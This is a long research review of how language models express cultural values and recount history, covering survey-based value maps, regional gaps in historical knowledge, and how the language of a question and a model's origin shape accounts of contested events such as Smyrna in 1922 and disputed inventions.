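But a Chinese company can train a model mostly on English. Takase and Honda estimate that nearly three-quarters of the training data for Qwen 3, the successor to the Qwen2.5 models on the map, was English. If Qwen2.5 had a similar mix, its position roughly fits the data explanation.

The language of the questions also matters. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and they acknowledge that the results might differ in Chinese or Arabic. When Liu and colleagues switched to Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's match with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.835 to 0.860. Asking in German made almost no difference to GPT-5's match with Germany, which was already higher than its match with China.

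Scores on the vertical axis are harder to explain by either data or nationality. Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.96 for secular values and Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.60, although both models come from the same company and series. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since these were two of the steadiest models in the study.

AceGPT-7B looks like a better test, because its developers tuned it on Arabic text for Arabic speakers. Nguyen and Ahmad report that it does not move toward Arab values, but it refused so often that this finding rests on very few answers. It answered the national pride question for none of the 30 prompts and the question about God for only four. The missing answers about God matter because religion is presumably one of the biggest differences between Jordan and Sweden. When they ran one prompt about God ten times, AceGPT answered five times, and its answers were spread across most of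 the ten-point scale.

Nguyen and Ahmad could place AceGPT only by filling in a middling answer for national pride. That put it at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They offer this only as an illustration and do not endorse the method. If the placement is accepted, AceGPT has a lower self-expression score than any of the ten models with a proper position, and it would have moved away from the Western cluster without reaching the Arab countries. Because the Arabic text was added in post-training, the result could not show what a mostly Arabic pretraining corpus would do.

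### Changing the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, neither of which affects the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Changing the order of the options could therefore make a model's answers appear to match those of a different country.

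They also tried to detect values without asking about them. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and had the models choose between them as if hiring. When the models were asked for two or three sentences of reasoning before giving a rating, the average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same request hardly affected preferences about hierarchy.

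Their most telling example is a retest of an earlier study, in which Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose whom to save and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and also found a hierarchy. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The ranking therefore appeared only when the model had to state a preference. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally, since post-training may simply have taught it to pick the neutral answer when there is one.

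Liu and colleagues got much steadier results. They asked each model to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, and gave it worked examples of the format. When they shuffled the options and altered the examples, the models' new scores for the 66 countries correlated with the original scores at between 0.966 and 0.998.

The two studies are compatible. Khan and colleagues measured how far individual answers moved, whereas a correlation across countries stays high if a change of format raises or lowers every country's score together. The broad order of countries, with the United States near the top and Egypt near the bottom, seems more stable than any single answer. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that nobody can try several formats and publish the most dramatic result. They do not conclude that such surveys are worthless.

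### Where newer models land

The GPT models in Tao and colleagues' study are now old. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on a 40-country version of the same map. They asked each model to estimate how a population would answer, first without naming a country and then naming each one.

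When no country was named, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for a mixed group of countries. Argentina and Uruguay were among the nearest five for every model, and Taiwan and the United States for three of the four. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand were in the sample but were not among the nearest five for any model. These results are not directly comparable with the older one, because the sample had no Nordic countries and estimating a population's answers is a different task from playing an average person.

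The four defaults still weren't at the world average. They were between 0.49 and 0.62 units from the typical country, while a point at the centre of this map would be 0.40 units away. Scholars dispute whether Argentina and Uruguay are Western, and whether the defaults count as Western depends on the answer.

Naming a country in the prompt partly corrected the skew, reducing the average error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models placed Iran most accurately, so a model can evidently reproduce Iranian values fairly well when asked about Iran and still leave them out of its default answer. The models placed Thailand least accurately, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, most of which have plenty of text online. Three of the models made countries look more self-expressive than their people had reported, and Qwen, the Chinese model, did so the most.

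### Are Western values the wrong ones?

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) questioned the usual assumption among critics of cultural skew that less of it would be better. They tested five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its survey answers matched those of each country's people. They then calculated the correlation between that ranking and the countries' ranking on each of the five WEIRD traits (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), where 0 would mean no relation.

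Every model leaned WEIRD, but to different degrees. GPT-3.5 scored 0.28 for "Western" and 0.42 for "democratic", while BLOOM scored 0.11 and 0.30. On the same measure, research papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, scored 0.46 for "Western", higher than the models. However, Zhou and colleagues used a single prompt format, and the small differences between models may disappear if the prompt is worded differently.

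They then had three models judge whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and used the majority verdict. In a sample of 150 answers, the verdicts matched human judgement 91% of the time. All three judges were also among the five models being tested.

BLOOM had the highest rate of violations, 15.6%, and GPT-4 the lowest, 11.9%. Zhou and colleagues see a tension between cultural variety and human rights, but the other models' results fit that interpretation poorly. Llama-3 leaned more WEIRD than Qwen but had a higher rate, 14.7% against 14.0%. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of all, had almost the same rate as Qwen, 13.9%. It had the highest rate, 16.7%, when the models were judged against the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

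Some of the violations are also doubtful. When asked how often "this country" prevents opposition candidates from running, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted that as a violation of the right to free elections. But the answer is a claim about what happens in a country, not an endorsement of it.

On some questions, however, the views of local majorities do conflict with human rights. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. Tuning a model to the typical Tajik answer would make it less Western, but it would also no longer reflect the views of the Tajiks who reject wife-beating outright, a dissenting minority whose position matches the Western default on this question.

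### From survey answers to accounts of the past

None of the ten questions on the map is about history. People's answers to such surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's answers predict what it does in ordinary use. Khan and colleagues found that values in one area are a poor guide even to values in another. When they grouped 65 countries using only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups barely matched those based on all six, both in real national data and in the models' imitations of it. If a preference for individualism does not reliably predict attitudes to hierarchy, it is unlikely to predict how a model explains the partition of India.

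It is not obvious which way a lean in values would tilt a historical account. A model that favours equality and participation might be more inclined to credit Brazilian abolition to the people who walked off the plantations, as critics of Western narratives would prefer. Secular values might have a more predictable effect. A model that attaches little importance to God could explain Iran's 1979 revolution through oil money and inflation and treat religion as incidental. That hypothesis is reasonable, but researchers would have to test it by reading what models write about the revolution.

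Daryani and colleagues brought the survey research closest to history by asking models about earlier years and comparing their estimates with surveys taken between about 1999 and 2023. In ten countries, values had moved steadily in one direction, and the models captured only 45% to 68% of the typical movement. In six others, including India, Indonesia and Zimbabwe, values had shifted one way and then turned back. The four models reproduced this reversal in four of 24 cases. For Zimbabwe, Claude's estimates reversed direction at the right time but captured only 19% of the movement.

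So the models described these societies as more static than they were, even over two decades that are well covered online. This could matter in a historical account, because it makes a people's present values look permanent. Daryani and colleagues add that the models may still contain the missing information, since the study showed only that putting a year in the prompt did not bring it out.

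## Do models know less about non-Western history?

A model that expresses opinions typical of Nordic countries might still answer many questions about the Ottoman Empire correctly. Researchers test this kind of knowledge by asking models factual questions about many parts of the world and comparing the scores.

### A test on 600 past societies

The broadest history test of this kind, *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024), takes its questions from Seshat, a databank of historical research. It uses about 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, mostly from 4000 BCE to 1850 CE. Each data point records whether a society had some feature, such as writing, law courts or war dogs, and whether the evidence is direct or inferred.

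One question, given to the models as a worked example, is whether chattel slavery was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in the Kingdom of Hawaii from 1778 to 1819. The correct answer is "absent". According to Seshat's note, Western writers sometimes translate the name of the lowest class, the *papa kauwā*, as "slaves", but "outcast" is probably better.

Because 47% of the correct answers are "present", a model could get nearly half the questions right by always giving that answer. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four options equal weight:

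$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose correct answer is option $k$, and $c_k$ is how many of those the model got right. Always answering "present" scores 25%, the same as guessing. The seven models scored between 33.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 46.0% (GPT-4-Turbo). They struggled even without the distinction between direct and inferred evidence. When the only options were "present" and "absent", the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts may have lowered the scores, since the printed instructions assign the letter B to "absent" and the questions assign it to "inferred present".

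| Region | GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Average of seven models (%) | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2 | 42.1 | 2,178 |
| Central and southern Asia | 46.7 | 40.7 | 8,140 |
| North America | 46.3 | 40.4 | 1,915 |
| North Africa and western Asia | 46.1 | 39.5 | 8,525 |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7 | 39.4 | 8,432 |
| Europe | 44.4 | 38.9 | 4,828 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6 | 36.5 | 1,547 |
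| Oceania | 38.0 | 35.5 | 1,012 |

Europe ranks sixth of the eight regions, which is hard to reconcile with a simple Western advantage. The high scores for the Americas aren't evidence of one either, because Seshat concentrates on societies that existed before colonisation, and its North American questions cover only Cahokia in the Mississippi valley and the Finger Lakes in New York. But Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania do have the lowest scores. GPT-4-Turbo scored 54.1% on Susiana, in south-western Iran, and 25.2% on the coast of Ghana, which is no better than guessing.

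Some of the regional differences may come from the periods the questions cover. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on the period since 1500 CE. A model can infer from the date alone that a village in 7500 BCE had no written fiction. The questions on Susiana reach back before 5000 BCE, so some of them may be easier for this reason.

Nobody appears to have published results for a 2026 model on this test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a catalogue page with results for each question, lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of models that work through a problem at length before answering, found that nobody had systematically compared them with other models on historical tasks. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced a newer set of 414 expert questions in 29 languages, but the results are also mainly for older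 models such as GPT-4o, which got 18.6% right. Evidence on recent models therefore has to come from other kinds of test.

### The Polish school-leaving exam

*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish state history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025, with all questions and instructions in Polish. The exams contain short questions, many about historical texts, maps or photographs, and an essay of at least 600 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model scored at or above the 94th percentile of human candidates.

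The exam covers Polish and world history about equally, so scores on the two can be compared. On the short questions, the top two models did almost equally well on both. The other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for instance, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish.

This could mean that the gap closes as models improve, or that the exam is too easy to reveal one, since the models get nearly everything right. The exam papers and official answers are also online, so the models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains much, because scores varied only modestly between years even though the 2023 exam paper had been online longest. Poland is an EU country with plenty of text online, so these results are a poor guide to how models handle Ghanaian history.

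### Does the gap close as models improve?

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) covers far more countries, with over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 of them, mostly taken from school, university and professional exams. The questions span 29 subjects, so the results are not only about history. The paper distinguishes widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as minor historical figures and folk practices.

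Four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on average on the locally recorded facts. For models that anyone can download, the average drop was 14.4 points, which suggests that better models have the same gap as weaker ones. But the averages are misleading, because the weakest models are close to the 25% that guessing would give and have little left to lose. Individual models show a different pattern:

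| Model | Widely documented facts (%) | Locally recorded facts (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 66.9 | 43.0 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 11.2 |

As models improve, they seem to learn the well-documented facts first and some of the local ones later, so the gap widens before it narrows. The categories also account for some of the gap, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by its estimate of whether English reference works reliably cover each fact. The "local" group therefore consists of facts that a model trained mostly on English was likely to miss. GPT-5.5's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

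Some questions were too hard for nearly all the models. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either English or the original language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, but more than 30% for a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about each of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most concerned population and health statistics, the kind social historians depend on. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49% to 50% on the other two countries. The three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on those two, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. The reference answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come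 from a single survey report, so the study is better evidence that the models know that report poorly than that they know Nigerian statistics poorly in general.

When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on official statistics. Models are less accurate on numbers than on names for every country, but the comparison with Britain and America suggests that this explains only part of the gap. Afolabi and colleagues think the form of the source matters, because the statistics are in tables in PDF reports, while training corpora are mostly prose.

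A test of only capitals, leaders and landmarks would have shown almost no gap. Even results on "culture" can vary widely depending on what the term covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an earlier study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

A model's score can also depend on the language of the question. In INCLUDE-2.0, the four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional facts in the original language than in English translation. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports a similar advantage for four leading models on most questions about local culture. An English-only test such as HiST-LLM may therefore underestimate what a strong model knows, although someone who asks in English will still get the worse answer. But in NaijaFacts, average accuracy on questions about Nigeria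 was 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English.

### When the questions decide the result

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models for complete lists, such as every stunt award a particular film was nominated for. Models of every family did worst on Africa and Asia and better on Europe and the Americas. But North America accounts for 78% of the 9,045 questions, leaving about 2,000 for the rest of the world. Most of the questions are about sport, entertainment, politics and films since 2000, so the study is much better evidence of a gap in general knowledge than in historical knowledge.

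*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 downloadable models on 8,640 quiz questions in French, and 29 of them did better on Africa than on Europe. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this partly to the choice of subjects. The African questions included Ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones included French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the heroine's pin in *The Hunger Games*, an American novel. These results seem to depend more on how well encyclopedias cover a subject than on which continent it belongs to.

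*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could record features such as dancing and singing from 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures. Most did worse on texts from North America and Oceania than on those from other regions. The difference for North America was not statistically significant in an analysis that also accounted for model, text and task.

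This is weaker evidence against a Western advantage than it may appear. The models were given the text, so the task tested reading rather than memory. The North American texts also presumably describe mostly Indigenous peoples, because anthropologists have traditionally studied societies very different from Western ones. As in HiST-LLM, the score for "North America" is therefore a poor measure of how well models know US history.

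In *EuraGovExam* (2026), 28 models read civil-service exams as images. Their average score was highest on Taiwan's exams (57%), second highest on the EU's (52%) and lowest on Japan's (35%), so the results don't divide neatly into West and non-West either. Few of the questions concern history, and the ranking may partly reflect how hard each exam is.

### How a test can hide the gap

A test can also miss a gap if it is based on the same sources as the model's training data. Suppose historians have established 1,000 facts about each of two countries. English sources record 900 facts about the first country and 100 about the second, and a model can reproduce 80% of the facts in English sources and no others. On a test written from English sources, the model will score 80% for both countries, even though it can reproduce 720 of the facts about the first country and only 80 of those about the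 second.

HiST-LLM has this weakness to some degree. Seshat's board chose societies from every inhabited continent, but its research assistants looked up the facts mostly in English-language publications. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the test to become harder as they add scholarship in other languages on places such as Latin America, China, Japan and Egypt. The models' high score on Latin America might fall if the questions drew more on Spanish and Portuguese work.

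ListQA is probably even more biased towards well-documented subjects. Its questions all come from Wikipedia tables, a common source of training text, and were selected for popular subjects. African subjects with tables detailed enough for these questions are already among the best documented on the continent. Models still did worse on Africa, which suggests that the full gap is larger than the test shows. None of these tests can cover facts that were never archived.

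### Right answers and historical narratives

A model could get full marks on a factual test about the end of slavery in Brazil and still tell only the monarchy's version of it. The "correct" answer can also involve a choice between accounts, as in the Hawaiian example, where it depends on how to translate the name of a social class. INCLUDE-2.0 has a category for questions whose accepted answer varies by country, including questions about speed limits, historical interpretations and disputed events. On the historical questions, the correct answer is whatever that country's examiners accept, so a model could score well by repeating official history and leaving out the country's dissenters. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' answers changed with the format of the question and from one run to the next, so one right answer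 is a poor guide to what a model will write in an essay.

The Polish exam did include essays, but the marks are a poor measure of how well the models interpret history. Some topics required an argument against the statement in the question, and the models tended to agree with it anyway. GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of its attempts. Trzoss and colleagues found that essays arguing the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, while those arguing the right side averaged 14.69.

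## Whose account do models give of contested events?

Researchers have tested whose account of a disputed event a model gives by making it choose between rival accounts, comparing what it writes with a reference version, and asking it the same question in different languages.

### Choosing between two governments' views

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, each involving two of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, they prepared a neutral description and a statement from each country's standpoint. The model could choose one statement as correct, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were incorrect or misleading. For the Greek Civil War of 1946–1949, the American statement presents US support for the government as a defence of Greek democracy, while the Soviet statement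 describes a popular movement for independence and objects to outside interference.

In 69 of the events, the United States or Britain was in dispute with the Soviet Union or China. The table combines the results for these events in two of the languages tested. The remaining answers were that both views were equally correct or that both were wrong.

| Model | Built in | Western view, in English (%) | Soviet or Chinese view, in English (%) | Western view, in Chinese (%) | Soviet or Chinese view, in Chinese (%) |
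|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 71 | 26 | 65 | 33 |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 61 | 29 | 52 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 45 | 20 | 43 | 29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | US | 36 | 16 | 28 | 12 |

Every model chose the Western view more often than the rival one, in both languages and for every pairing of countries. A model's country of origin poorly predicted its choices. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American view in 64% of disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet view in 28%. The American model Llama-4-Maverick most often answered that both views were equally correct.

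Salnikov and colleagues describe the effect of language as marginal, which is roughly true of the totals, but some individual shifts were larger. On the 14 events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose China's view three times in English and six in Chinese. Qwen shifted toward the American view, choosing it four times in English and seven in Chinese.

Salnikov and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward the United States. But the test does not establish which view of an event is more accurate, and preferring the better-supported view isn't bias. For example, a model should reject the Soviet statement on the Korean War if it repeated Moscow's claim that South Korea attacked first.

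The wording may also have favoured one side. In the Greek example, the American statement names the Truman Doctrine, the 1947 policy of helping governments resist communism, and describes aid that the United States gave. The Soviet statement refers vaguely to "certain Western powers" and mostly reports what Moscow thought of them. A model might choose the American statement as "correct" simply because more of it can be checked.

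Telling the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes made little difference. On the US–China events, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 11 times without the instruction and 12 times with it. Labelling each view with its country had a much larger effect on GigaChat-Max, which chose the American view twice instead of 10 times and called the views equally correct for nine events. With the labels, GPT-4o-mini still chose the American view 10 times.

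Salnikov and colleagues then swapped the labels, so that the Chinese view was presented as American and the American view as Chinese. Qwen and Llama rejected both views as incorrect or misleading for 10 of the 14 events, and GPT-4o-mini did so for seven. This was arguably the right answer, because a statement attributed to the wrong government is misleading, though the researchers suggest that the swap may have confused the models. The rejections also show that these models weren't just picking whichever view had an American label.

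### Documented facts and official denials

HistoricalMisinfo, the dataset that Ortu and colleagues built from cases like the Kyshtym disaster, is closer to ordinary chatbot use than asking a model to choose between two prepared statements. It covers 500 events in 45 countries and regions, nearly all since 1900. Each event has a factual account, based on mainstream scholarship, and a documented revisionist one. The researchers turned every event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a policy brief.

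Five mid-sized models answered all 5,500 prompts, and three other models judged the answers. An answer failed if most judges decided it was no closer to the factual account than to the revisionist one. Ortu and colleagues then repeated the test with prompts that asked for the revisionist version.

| Model | Failed with neutral prompts (%) | Failed when the user asked for the revisionist version (%) |
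|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

With neutral prompts, the models rarely presented the revisionist version as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini did so in about one answer in 1,100 (0.8% of its failures), and Mistral-7B in about one in 75 (4.2% of its failures). Most failing answers softened or omitted the worst of what happened, or treated the two versions as equally valid.

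Failures were most common in social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and least common in fact-checks, structured records and textbook chapters. Some of these failures are hard to blame on the models, since debate arguments require a paragraph on each side and a museum label has room for only about 80 words. When given a prompt for a label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, which didn't name Kyshtym, the model invented a dam burst. This was a serious error, but it didn't repeat the Soviet version of events.

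The exact rates depend on the judge. One judge failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failed 28.2% of them, although all three ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst. Five people also rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. That agreement is reassuring, but the sample is very small for a dataset of this size.

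The jump in the last column of the table mostly reflects the models following instructions. The prompts asked them to write as patriots, to defend a country against "false accusations" or to "challenge the mainstream Western narrative", and they usually did. A model that writes a one-sided speech on request may still give the documented facts to the next person who asks. McKenna and Tshuma's students might also reasonably ask a model to "challenge the mainstream Western narrative" when looking for African theorists. Complying is harmful when the alternative account denies a massacre, but a model trained to refuse all such requests would be less useful to critics of Western history.

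HistoricalMisinfo also barely tests how models treat the West's own record, including whether they play down colonial violence. China, Russia, Germany, Japan, Guinea, North Korea and the Philippines supply 84% of its events. The United States and Britain have two each, and France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal have none. No professional historians helped to compile the dataset, and most of its sources are English-language or Western academic works, so a model that always followed mainstream Western scholarship would get a nearly perfect score.

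The results for Guinea complicate the critics' claim. Across its 50 events, 38.4% of answers failed, compared with 11.4% for Germany and 12.2% for Russia, which have about 75 events each. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a lack of English-language documentation may make models more susceptible to alternative accounts. In their example from Guinea, the revisionist account comes from the country's own post-independence government, which presented its Cultural Revolution as the creation of a unified national identity. A model with little information about an African country may therefore favor its rulers' official account or invent one, neither of which is a Western account.

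### Asia Minor in 1922

Salnikov and colleagues found only small overall effects of language, but they gave the models both accounts. When a model has to produce an account from its training alone, the language of the question may determine which one it gives.

The events of 1922 in Asia Minor are a good test of whose account a model gives, because Greeks and Turks remember them so differently. Turkish forces defeated the Greek army and took the port of Smyrna, now İzmir. Fire destroyed much of the city, and hundreds of thousands of Christians fled. Greeks call this the Asia Minor Catastrophe, while in Turkey it is the victorious end of the War of Independence. Each side has blamed the other for the fire. A writer's choice between the two names puts either the refugees or the army at the centre of the story.

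Christos Papaioannou compared accounts of these events by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models' terms, the side they blamed and their historical framing all varied with the language of the prompt. He calls this "algorithmic mirroring" and argues that readers who use only one language may never see the other account because the model selectively omits it. His comparison was qualitative and covered one event, so it shows that models can give different accounts in different languages, but not how often they do.

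### Who invented the radio?

In *Same question, different history*, a much larger study of a less painful subject, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the language of a question changes the answer. They asked 11 models from the United States, China and Europe, in 12 languages, about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and collected 75,896 usable answers. Another model then recorded which of the rival claimants each answer named.

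| Claimant | Dispute | Associated language | Named when asked in that language (%) | Named when asked in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable-type printing | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
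| The Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

Almost everyone hears about the Wright brothers, but someone who asks in Portuguese is more likely to hear about Santos-Dumont, the Brazilian aviator. Guey and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that controlled for answer length, question form, how widely a nation commemorates the claimant and how dominant the claimant is in the dispute. In that model, asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.80, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%.

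The models usually acknowledged that credit was disputed. They treated the question as open in 60.5% of answers, and in 34.9% they named a main inventor but also mentioned a rival or acknowledged a dispute. They gave a single name as settled fact in only 4.6%. That share was 11.2% when the question was just who invented something, and 3.1% when it named two candidates. A user who already knows of a rival is therefore more likely to get an answer that acknowledges the dispute.

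Single-name answers were most common for insulin (23.6%), the liquid-fuel rocket (16.2%) and the airplane (10.0%). Guey and colleagues note that each has a dominant English-speaking claimant and less famous rivals from elsewhere. The periodic table came next (9.0%), however, and it is usually credited to the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev. Models also named Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian, in nearly every answer about radio, whatever the language. These results suggest that worldwide fame helps a claimant keep the credit, and that English-speaking claimants often benefit because so many of them are famous.

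The advantage of the home language does not seem to depend much on the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. When Guey and colleagues controlled for this, the odds ratio fell only from 1.59 to 1.50. But Wikipedia is a small part of what people write in a language. The rest includes school websites, news reports and, in some countries, a great deal of state media.

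The study has other limits. Nine of the 12 languages are European, most of the disputes concern Western science and technology, and models did all the coding. A second model from another company agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an answer named a claimant, but no person checked a sample. The models also nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it.

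### Disputed land and disputed battles

The language of a question about territory can also change a model's answer. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced 726 questions about 251 disputed territories, in 49 languages. In its opening example, a model assigns a territory to Spain when asked in Spanish or English, and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The English answer agrees with the European claimant, but one example cannot show whether English answers usually do. The models that existed in 2023 were also much weaker than today's.

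Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested models in four languages on ordinary factual questions and on politically sensitive disputes, mostly in East Asia. On factual questions, the answers varied mainly with the language of the question. On disputes, the model's home country also mattered, and its influence was strongest when that country was a party to the dispute.

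This seems to conflict with Salnikov and colleagues' finding that a Russian model preferred American views to Soviet ones. The choice of subjects may explain the difference. A developer has more reason to control what its model writes about a current quarrel with a neighbouring country than about the Pig War, an Anglo-American border dispute of 1859 in Salnikov and colleagues' dataset. A Russian company also has less reason to defend all the positions of the Soviet Union, which no longer exists.

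Even when rival accounts come from sources in different languages, a model may merge them into one. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) gave a model conflicting claims from Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia about the Night Attack at Târgoviște, Vlad the Impaler's raid on an Ottoman camp in 1462, and asked it for a neutral summary. With a standard prompt, the model often adopted one side's version, for instance on whether the attack succeeded, and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When the prompt told it to preserve the conflict, it attributed each claim to its source and scored 1.00. The model could therefore report the disagreement, but did not do so reliably unless told to. The experiment covered only one battle, and other disputes may be harder to set out as clearly.

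Wikipedia's language editions can also differ greatly. In the same study, Romanian Wikipedia consistently covered Soviet deportations from Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, while Russian Wikipedia largely left them out. A model that reproduces the standard account in each language would pass this difference on to its users.

### Do American and Chinese models write different histories?

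If a model's home country shaped its view of the past, American models should agree with one another more than with Chinese ones. Celli and Samal tested this with six models in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*. They asked each model for a table covering Iran, the United States, China, Russia and France at 50-year intervals from 1600 to 2000. The table used numerical codes for population, territory, social structure and the main source of elites' power.

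The American models tended to attribute elite power to wealth and the shaping of opinion, while the Chinese models tended to attribute it to force. The Chinese models also described societies as more autocratic than the American models did. But on social structure and population, pairs of models from different countries often agreed as closely as pairs from the same country.

The difference over elites is weak evidence of two national histories. Each model produced its table only once, so some of the difference may be random. The codes for elite power were 0 for control of infrastructure, 0.1 for force, 0.2 for managing opinion and 0.3 for wealth. These are categories, but the analysis treats them as amounts, so wealth counts as three times force.

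The choice of models is also a problem, because one of the three "American" models, Perplexity's R1 1776, is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity modified to remove Chinese censorship. On elite power, the codes from these two versions correlated at only 0.34, while those from the three Chinese models correlated at between 0.46 and 0.82. Both versions learned from the same pretraining corpus, so the corpus cannot explain the difference between them. Perplexity's changes or chance might explain it.

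The extent to which models agree looks different when they are compared with human readers. In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash short descriptions of 106 decades in the history of places such as Rome, China and Mexico. Each model assigned every decade to one of five phases, from growth to crisis, in a theory of how societies rise and fall. Three students did the same.

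Celli and Spathoulas measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The models agreed with each other more than the students did in the first trial, scoring 0.330 against 0.091. In a second trial, with only three phases and three different students, the models agreed slightly less than the students, scoring 0.228 against 0.253. None of these scores is high. The students had no expertise in history, and historians might have agreed more.

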